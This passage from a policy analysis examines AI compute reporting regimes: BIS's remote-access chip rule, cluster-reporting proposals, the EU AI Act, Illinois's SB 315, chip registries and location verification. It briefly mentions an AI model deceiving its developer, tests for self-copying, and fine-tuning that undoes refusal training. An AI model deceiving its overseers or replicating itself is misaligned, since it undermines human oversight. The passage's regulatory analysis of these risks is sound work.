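However, the presumption applies only when a data centre doesn't answer, so a data centre can avoid it by passing on whatever its customers say. That answer may go through a reseller and an operator before it reaches the chip seller, and all three earn money if the deal goes ahead. A false statement is at least easier to punish than a failure to ask, and the paperwork shows who made it.

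The supplier also has less control over the chips once they are installed, so BIS put a separate duty on whoever has them. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an "in-country transfer", even though the chips do not move. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US parts does not cover a foreign-made server containing US chips if the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

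### What reaches the government

Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that overseas data centres serving companies in China and other listed countries must identify their end users. That is right, but the data centres identify them mainly to the firms that sell them chips. The rule combines several duties, and only some of them send information to BIS:

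| Duty | Who must act | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a sale or change of use above the threshold | Supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator | An application |
| Checks on the data centre's customers | The data centre makes them and the supplier obtains the results | Nothing, unless it asks |
| Warning that a later change of use may need a licence | Supplier, to the buyer | Nothing |
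| Report on shipments to US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Supplier | A report each month |
| Use of the exception for recommender systems | Supplier | A filing on the customer and its compute |

The third row covers a warning that suppliers must send with unlicensed shipments, so that the buyer can't later claim ignorance. The last two rows list reporting duties in the strict sense, but neither duty covers an ordinary rental.

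The monthly reports come from a separate part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier reports the shipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the month after shipment.

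BIS can learn from these reports that a US cloud company has received 20,000 chips in Johor, but usually not who rents them. The reports are closer to a record of where hardware goes than to Form 1099-DA, which identifies the customer. They also cover the recipients BIS worries about least, since the others need a licence.

The other report concerns recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to decide which products or posts to show. BIS exempts compute that a restricted company uses only for this purpose. A system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

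Relying on the exception safely requires knowing what the chips are doing. A social media company could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night on the same machines, and the data centre would have trouble detecting this without access to the company's code. Katten also points out that the regulation contradicts its preamble. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says that data centres already serving them need a licence after 90 days.

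In all other cases, companies pass information to each other and BIS can ask for it later, much as exchanges keep names under FATF's travel rule. BIS will probably learn most from licence applications, which should describe restricted customers in some detail, although the applicants will mostly be firms willing to obey the rules.

### Data centres inside the United States

An export control applies when something leaves the country or changes use abroad. National Law Review observes that the text therefore does not cover chips installed in a US data centre. A Chinese company that rents 32,500 H100s in Virginia needs no licence under section 744.24, and the reporting duty in the IaaS proposal does not appear to be in force. If the same company rents 800 chips in Norway, the rule applies, even if an American company runs the data centre.

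Crypto tax reporting has the opposite gap, since the IRS gets no forms from foreign exchanges. BIS worked with a statute about exports, and Treasury is waiting for CARF, so neither arrangement is based on a judgment about where the risk is greatest.

The gap may matter less than the example suggests, because US investigators can subpoena a company in Virginia, and a Chinese developer may hesitate to put its most valuable model within their reach. But a restricted company that only wants computing capacity could now find it easier to use a US data centre than a Malaysian one, even though the rule is meant to keep US computing power from it.

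### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports the whole rule, because BIS seems to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide as well as the export of chips. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such services, which strengthens the doubt.

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreign adversaries' use of chips and other technology through the cloud. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS used a power it had asked Congress for and not received.

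BIS can reasonably defend at least part of the rule. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and a licence for chips that will serve a Chinese company through a data centre still applies to the sale of the chips. A bill that Congress has not finished passing is also weak evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

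The change-of-use provision is harder to defend. If a Thai company already owns its chips and starts renting them to a Chinese company, nobody exports anything, and the only change is that the Chinese company logs in to use them. BIS has to argue that this is a transfer of the chips, although it advised for years that such a service transmits nothing to the user. A court could strike down this provision and uphold the duty on suppliers, and the rule would then have little effect on chips already abroad.

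### Whether rentals were illegal all along

BIS also claims that many of these rentals already needed a licence. The 2023 rule covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to the new preamble, this has always included cases where the entity was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of the centre's compute. BIS says companies that broke the 2023 rule should report themselves.

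The older provision and the new one cover different arrangements. If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to a Chinese company, the company has only 20% of the compute, but the new rule applies because those chips far exceed its threshold of 12 million TPP. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to the company, those 600 total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but a supplier that sold the chips for this purpose would need a licence under the older rule as BIS reads it.

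The word "for" can have this meaning. In ordinary English, a chip that a data centre buys mainly to serve one company is a chip for that company. Still, the 50% test does not appear in the 2023 wording, and BIS's guidance had told suppliers that computing services were outside the regulations. BIS can also address remote access explicitly, as it did in a January rule on chip sales to China, which requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

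The provision's history makes the claim even harder to assess. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 requirement out of section 744.23, and that BIS then declined to enforce the rule. A supplier trying to comply in late 2025 could have had trouble identifying which provision was in force. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair.

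The claim also makes the new licensing process riskier for those who need it. A data centre that already serves restricted companies above the threshold must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue serving them. Filing an application by then is not enough. If a Chinese company uses most of the data centre's compute, the application may be evidence of a violation going back years. Some operators will presumably drop the customer and say nothing, so BIS will learn less than it would have from a rule that applied only to the future.

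### The first weeks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed.

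Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. In early November it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That policy resembles the 50% test in BIS's reading of the older provision, but it would not protect operators under the new one. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow it and still rent out more than six times the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

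Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report of 12 November cited by The Tech Portal. FinCEN had feared a similar rush over self-hosted wallets. Early contracts will not help the Chinese companies for long, because existing customers get only the 90 days. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect China's interests.

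CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that on 24 November Malaysia advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed. A data centre can check names against a list far more easily than it can check who owns its customer's customer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use the country to evade them.

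Banks have gone further than either government. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have asked clients in the region who uses their chips and whether they comply with the rule. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The rule places no duty on a bank merely for lending, but a borrower that loses its customers or its supply of chips may not repay. Unlike most data centres, banks also have decades of practice at asking who is behind a company.

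BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and, as of early December, does not appear to have amended the rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists questions BIS has yet to answer, including how it will judge applications and what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

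## Duties on developers that train on their own hardware

Self-hosted crypto wallets belong mostly to individuals, and there are far too many of them for a tax authority to supervise. The companies that train AI models on their own hardware include Google, Meta and SpaceX. Requiring cloud providers to report on their customers would miss much of this training, because a company using its own hardware is not a customer. But a government can easily find these companies and could order them to report on themselves.

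### Who owns the hardware

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading AI developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
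| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent, Meta, which also rents |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its parent, SpaceX |

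OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Together they account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table, or 48%. So even if cloud providers had to report on every customer, American or foreign, their reports would leave out about half of the computing power in the table. That share is rough because the estimates have wide ranges, and Meta's rentals would reduce it a little. The figures also cover research and everyday use of finished models, as well as training.

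Renting is also getting harder to distinguish from owning. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, while Google rents capacity to Anthropic and also trains on its own machines. If the duty covered only cloud providers, SpaceX would have to report a rival's training run but not its own, and Anthropic could fairly object to that.

A duty on everyone who owns a large cluster would avoid this result, and few companies would have to report. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta are major cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

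### The cluster-reporting proposal

The US government proposed a duty on both developers and owners in September 2024. BIS set it out in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company or person would have had to notify BIS of either of the following, if it was under way or planned for the next six months:

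- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- the acquisition, development or possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

The training-run trigger applies whether the developer rents or owns the hardware. The cluster trigger applies to whoever has the hardware, even if only customers use it. As in California's SB 1047, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, so a company could train a reportable model on 32,500 H100s without having to report its cluster. The proposal settled some counting questions, such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations (it is), but like SB 1047 it did not specify a number format.

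The two triggers would also have let BIS check some of the reports. When OpenAI trained a model on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI would have reported the training run and Microsoft the cluster, so BIS could have checked whether the two reports were consistent. When Google trained a model in its own data centre, both reports would have come from Google, so BIS could not have compared them with another company's report.

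The proposal covered US companies' foreign branches, so a US company could not have avoided the duty by training in Norway. Neither this proposal nor the IaaS proposal covered a foreign company training in its own building outside the United States.

Notices would have been due quarterly, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond if BIS wanted something clarified. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

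BIS planned to ask about four subjects: the training and its protection against attack, who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected them, the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws), and anything else relevant to safety or national security. It was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. A cloud provider would have to rely on its customer to answer most of these questions. The developer knows the answers, which is a good reason to put the duty on developers even when they rent hardware.

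The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from "any person" to carry it out, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. BIS reasoned that military suppliers will build on these models, so the government needs to know which exist and how reliable they are. BIS had already used the Act in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of AI developers. A company could have argued that a permanent quarterly report on safety tests goes well beyond an industry study, though the Act's wording is broad. A developer's report on its own work would at least avoid the problem that cloud providers face over customers' records under the Stored Communications Act.

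BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, all of them large technology companies. That is far fewer than the thousands of brokers Treasury thought its crypto rule might cover.

In November 2024, the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed. Two months later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the rule was based, and BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule. The Defense Production Act does not depend on that order, so a later administration could propose much the same rule.

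### Laws that bind the developer wherever it trains

The European Union and three US states have enacted duties on developers. Under all four laws, these duties depend on how much compute went into the model, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer sends | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing it will; reports of serious incidents | European Commission | August 2025 |
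| California's SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
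| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use; a disclosure statement; a redacted audit report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Only the EU law makes the size of the training run a reason to report. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must send the Commission information showing that the model meets this threshold. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. According to the Act's preamble, developers plan their compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. But the duty applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model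 to itself, or sells it only elsewhere, may never have to send a notice.

Illinois's law follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based.

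From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars developers with more than $500 million in revenue from developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts, and lists everyone who owns at least 5% of a private company or at least 50% of a public one. This resembles what a cloud provider would collect in a know-your-customer check. But the Act doesn't require the developer to tell the state when a training run begins, how much compute it uses or where the chips are.

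Incident reports have gaps too. Under the Illinois definition, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and did nothing visible with them, the developer would have no duty to report the theft as such. Both federal proposals would have had developers report how they protected their weights. Illinois does require a report when a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

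The revenue test leaves out some developers that a government would probably want to hear from. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It would have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about each model it releases, but it would not have to file the disclosure statement, send summaries of risks from internal use or hire an auditor.

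Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set a federal minimum but generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective, according to a 19 November outline described in Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

### A company reporting on itself

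Danish taxpayers evaded tax on 37% of the income that only they reported. A large AI developer would probably report more honestly, but mostly for the same reasons that large employers do. Many people work on a big training run, and the company needs accurate records to carry it out, so it could hardly deny that the run took place.

Smaller lies are easier to tell. A developer whose run took 1.1 × 10^26 operations could report 0.9 × 10^26 by assuming a lower utilisation, and few of its own staff would know enough to object. Test results are even easier to skew, because the developer chooses how hard to test. It can truthfully report that a model failed at a dangerous task after giving it few attempts and no useful tools.

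Whistleblower protection raises the probability that somebody will speak up, which is ε in the model by Kleven and colleagues. SB 315 forbids developers to punish "covered employees" who report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the term covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who knows how many chips a training job used may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

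Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no such duty in the other two states. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. It may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the state receives a redacted report. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient that Tuch saw in underwriters.

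The audit covers the developer's safety framework and its published reports. It does not directly cover the disclosure statement or the separate duty to report incidents. A developer that avoids the law by understating its compute also escapes the audit, because a company that claims to be under 10^26 operations doesn't have to hire an auditor. Someone outside the company would have to check the hardware to detect this.

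The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Failing to report an incident can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

### Checking the hardware from outside

A chip registry would list each advanced AI chip by serial number and record who holds it, and owners would update it when they sold or moved a chip. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) recommended such a registry. Its first entries would come from manufacturers' sales, so an authority could compare the cluster a developer declared with the number of chips it had bought.

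Inspectors would not need to count every chip. Suppose a developer has registered 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector picks 90 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 90 are there is

0.95^90 ≈ 0.01

so the inspector has a 99% chance of discovering that chips are missing, as long as the developer can't forge serial numbers.

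A registry is less independent for Google, which designs many of its own AI chips and uses them in its own data centres. But other companies make those chips, so the registry could collect data from the manufacturers. A registry also gives only an upper limit on training compute, because a developer with 100,000 chips may be using them to train one enormous model or to answer questions from millions of users.

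Location verification checks where a chip is without a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

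Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 4 milliseconds of asking, the chip is within 600 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip may well be in Johor, but it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because an overloaded network can also delay the signal.

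The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory for some chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, after which the Commerce Department would have to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can report where its chips are.

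The Act targets smuggling and covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover a cluster that Meta or SpaceX runs in Texas or Tennessee. If the technology works abroad, Congress could extend the Act to large domestic clusters fairly cheaply, but lawmakers would have to explain why American companies should let the government track equipment they may lawfully own.

Malaysia intends to put a reporting duty on the data centre itself, whoever uses it. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants to know who operates each centre, where it is and how many chips it has. The law would also cover electricity use and the largest customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. It would apply only to chips under US export controls, and the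 government expects to present a bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators who rent out only space and power may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. A developer that trains models in its own data centre would have that information.

Electricity use is a useful warning sign but a poor way to count chips. Epoch AI's documentation puts the power of an H100, including its share of the server and other equipment, at about 1,450 watts, and that of a newer GB200 at about 2,090. A whole data centre may draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as its computers. A site that draws 50 megawatts at full load could therefore hold 20,000 to 31,000 H100s, or 14,000 to 22,000 GB200s. Since a GB200 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, the site's computing power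 could be anywhere between 20,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or some way to track individual chips.

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the biggest ones with satellite images and building permits, without any legal power to demand information. A government could use the same methods to find an owner that had failed to report, and then ask for its purchase records.

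### Whether training compute is the right trigger

Every duty on developers described here depends on a threshold number of operations. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Smaller models often outperform larger ones. In one of Hooker's examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat a Falcon model with 180 billion that had been released about seven months earlier. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment of training data, the Llama model took about a fifth of the compute. Better data, training on another model's outputs and access to tools can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

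Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this but defend thresholds for a narrower purpose. Compute is easy to measure, developers know it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. No test of a model's capabilities has all these advantages, because none can be run before the model exists. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

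Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to file a notice and answer some questions, a harmless model above the threshold means some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and newer models have made that more likely. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by the same estimate, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding.

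Supporters of thresholds can answer that the largest runs usually reach a new capability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes this argument, reasoning that better methods let small developers catch up with last year's best models but also let large developers move further ahead. A regulator that watches the leaders therefore gets some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) provides some support, finding that much of the past decade's gain in efficiency came from methods that help most at large scale, so small models improved a good deal more slowly than earlier estimates suggested.

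Inference-time compute is a harder problem for the thresholds. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on each question for longer. Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this weakens rules based on training compute, because a model trained below the threshold may perform like one trained above it if its user uses enough compute on each answer. Illinois counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but neither counts the compute used to run the finished model.

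A training run of 10^26 operations is also no longer exceptional for the leading developers. All of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025, running at 40% utilisation and used for nothing else, could have completed one in about 40 hours. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Hooker proposes adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. The EU law allows both, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it, but Illinois would have to amend its statute.

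A capacity threshold like the one for clusters in the 2024 proposal is less sensitive to these changes, because it applies whether the chips are training a model or running one. But it reveals much less about any particular model. If developers continue to shift compute from training to use, a government may have to ask owners about their hardware, and ask developers what their models can do as well as how large the training runs were.

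## Open-weight models and training shared among many owners

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can report how it trained the model and how customers use it. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone can now download K3, change it and run it, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot therefore gave up much of its knowledge of how people use K3. Other groups have trained models over the internet on chips that belong to dozens or hundreds of contributors. In both cases, a government that wants a report must first work out whom to ask.

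### Training, publication, modification and use

A reporting duty could cover four different acts in the life of an open-weight model:

| Act | Who knows about it | What a duty can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents | The size and dates of the run, as for any other model |
| Publication | Everyone | Plans to publish, if the report comes before the release |
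| Modification | Whoever retrains the model, and the firm that rents them the chips | Mainly large or hosted modifications |
| Use | The user, and the firm that runs the model for them, if there is one | Hosted use |

The original training is the easiest part to cover with a reporting duty. Moonshot needed a large cluster whether or not it planned to release the weights, so a duty on developers or compute providers works as well here as for a closed model.

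A report that model weights will be published is useful only if it arrives before release, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Moonshot AI voluntarily gave the public some notice by offering its model through its own services first and promising the full weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

People can modify and use open-weight models on any sufficiently powerful machine. Someone who runs one on her own computer is in much the same position as someone with a self-hosted wallet, because no firm is needed and therefore none knows what she does.

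### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The term does not mean a cloud provider. Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold, and another 126 that might be.

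Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the training data summary.

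The exemption from technical documentation removes only a record-keeping duty, not a reporting duty, because even publishers without the exemption give the authorities this documentation only on request. For a publisher in Beijing, the exemption from appointing an EU representative may matter more, because it leaves the Commission with nobody inside the EU to ask.

A publisher can also lose the exemption through its licence. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists disqualifying terms, including bans on commercial use and limits on the number of users. A licence may still require credit to the developer. InfoQ (2025) reports that the licence for Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, adds a requirement for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. The Commission could treat this requirement as credit if it only meant displaying the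 model's name, but K2 would probably not count as open source if the product's owner had to negotiate a separate licence.

The exemption for open models does not apply above 10^25 operations, where the law presumes systemic risk. The provider of an open model must then meet every duty that applies to a closed one, including the notice to the Commission within two weeks, the only routine report that the EU requires about large training runs.

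Open models are now close to that threshold. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Another 0.6 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold.

### One third of the original compute

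A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and expects most fine-tuning to use far less compute.

K2 makes a good example because its developers published the necessary figures. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. For the modification, take the fine-tuning that turned another model, Covenant-72B, into a chatbot. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, put it at about 14.8 billion tokens. Fine-tuning K2 on the same amount of text gives:

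- original training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations
- one third of that: about 9.9 × 10^23
- fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.8 × 10^21

The fine-tuning uses about 0.1% of the original training compute and would have to be 350 times larger to reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it takes about 2,000 hours on an H100 and costs $4,000, while a run large enough to reach the threshold would cost $1.4 million.

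The Commission had first considered a much stricter test. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, an April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations. The $4,000 run would have fallen just below it, but a slightly longer run would have made its owner a provider. The draft test would probably have covered many small companies with little to report.

Under the final test, a company that uses 9 × 10^23 operations to modify K2 is not a provider, even though a company that trains a model from scratch with 10^23 normally is. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model, so the same modification could count when made to a small model but not to a large one, although the modified large model is likely to be more capable.

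According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a modifier who can't know or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold, which is one third of 10^23 FLOP for models without systemic risk. If the Kimi Team had not published K2's figures, the threshold for modifying it would have been about 30 times lower. Whether a publisher discloses these figures therefore affects how much users can modify a model before they take on duties.

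It is also unclear how to treat a company that retrains the same model every few months. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together. They probably should, since the Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

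A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

The deeper objection is that compute measures how much someone changed a model but not in what way. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while using hundreds of times less compute than the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a regulator would receive reports on many harmless chatbots and have no easy way to tell which modifications were dangerous.

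### A modification that was large enough

In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing code, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush later described how Cursor had continued training K2.5 on data that emphasised code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

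Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the EU's threshold for modifiers. Assuming K2.5 took at least as much compute as K2, the total would be at least 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. These figures are rough. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, not of all compute, and Robinson had a reason to stress Cursor's own work, since critics were accusing the company of hiding its use of another company's model.

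Cursor also had an intermediary. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others to train and run. Fireworks would have billed for whatever part of the training ran on its platform, so it could have reported a large modification even while the public didn't know which model Cursor had modified. The US cloud proposal would not have required such a report, because it covered only foreign customers and its interim threshold was 10^26 operations.

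### Hosting platforms

A few websites host many of the open-weight models that people download. Hugging Face, which hosts K3, is an obvious candidate for a reporting duty. It knows which account uploaded a model, when, and how large the file is. A government could require such sites to report every new model above a certain size, and would have few firms to supervise.

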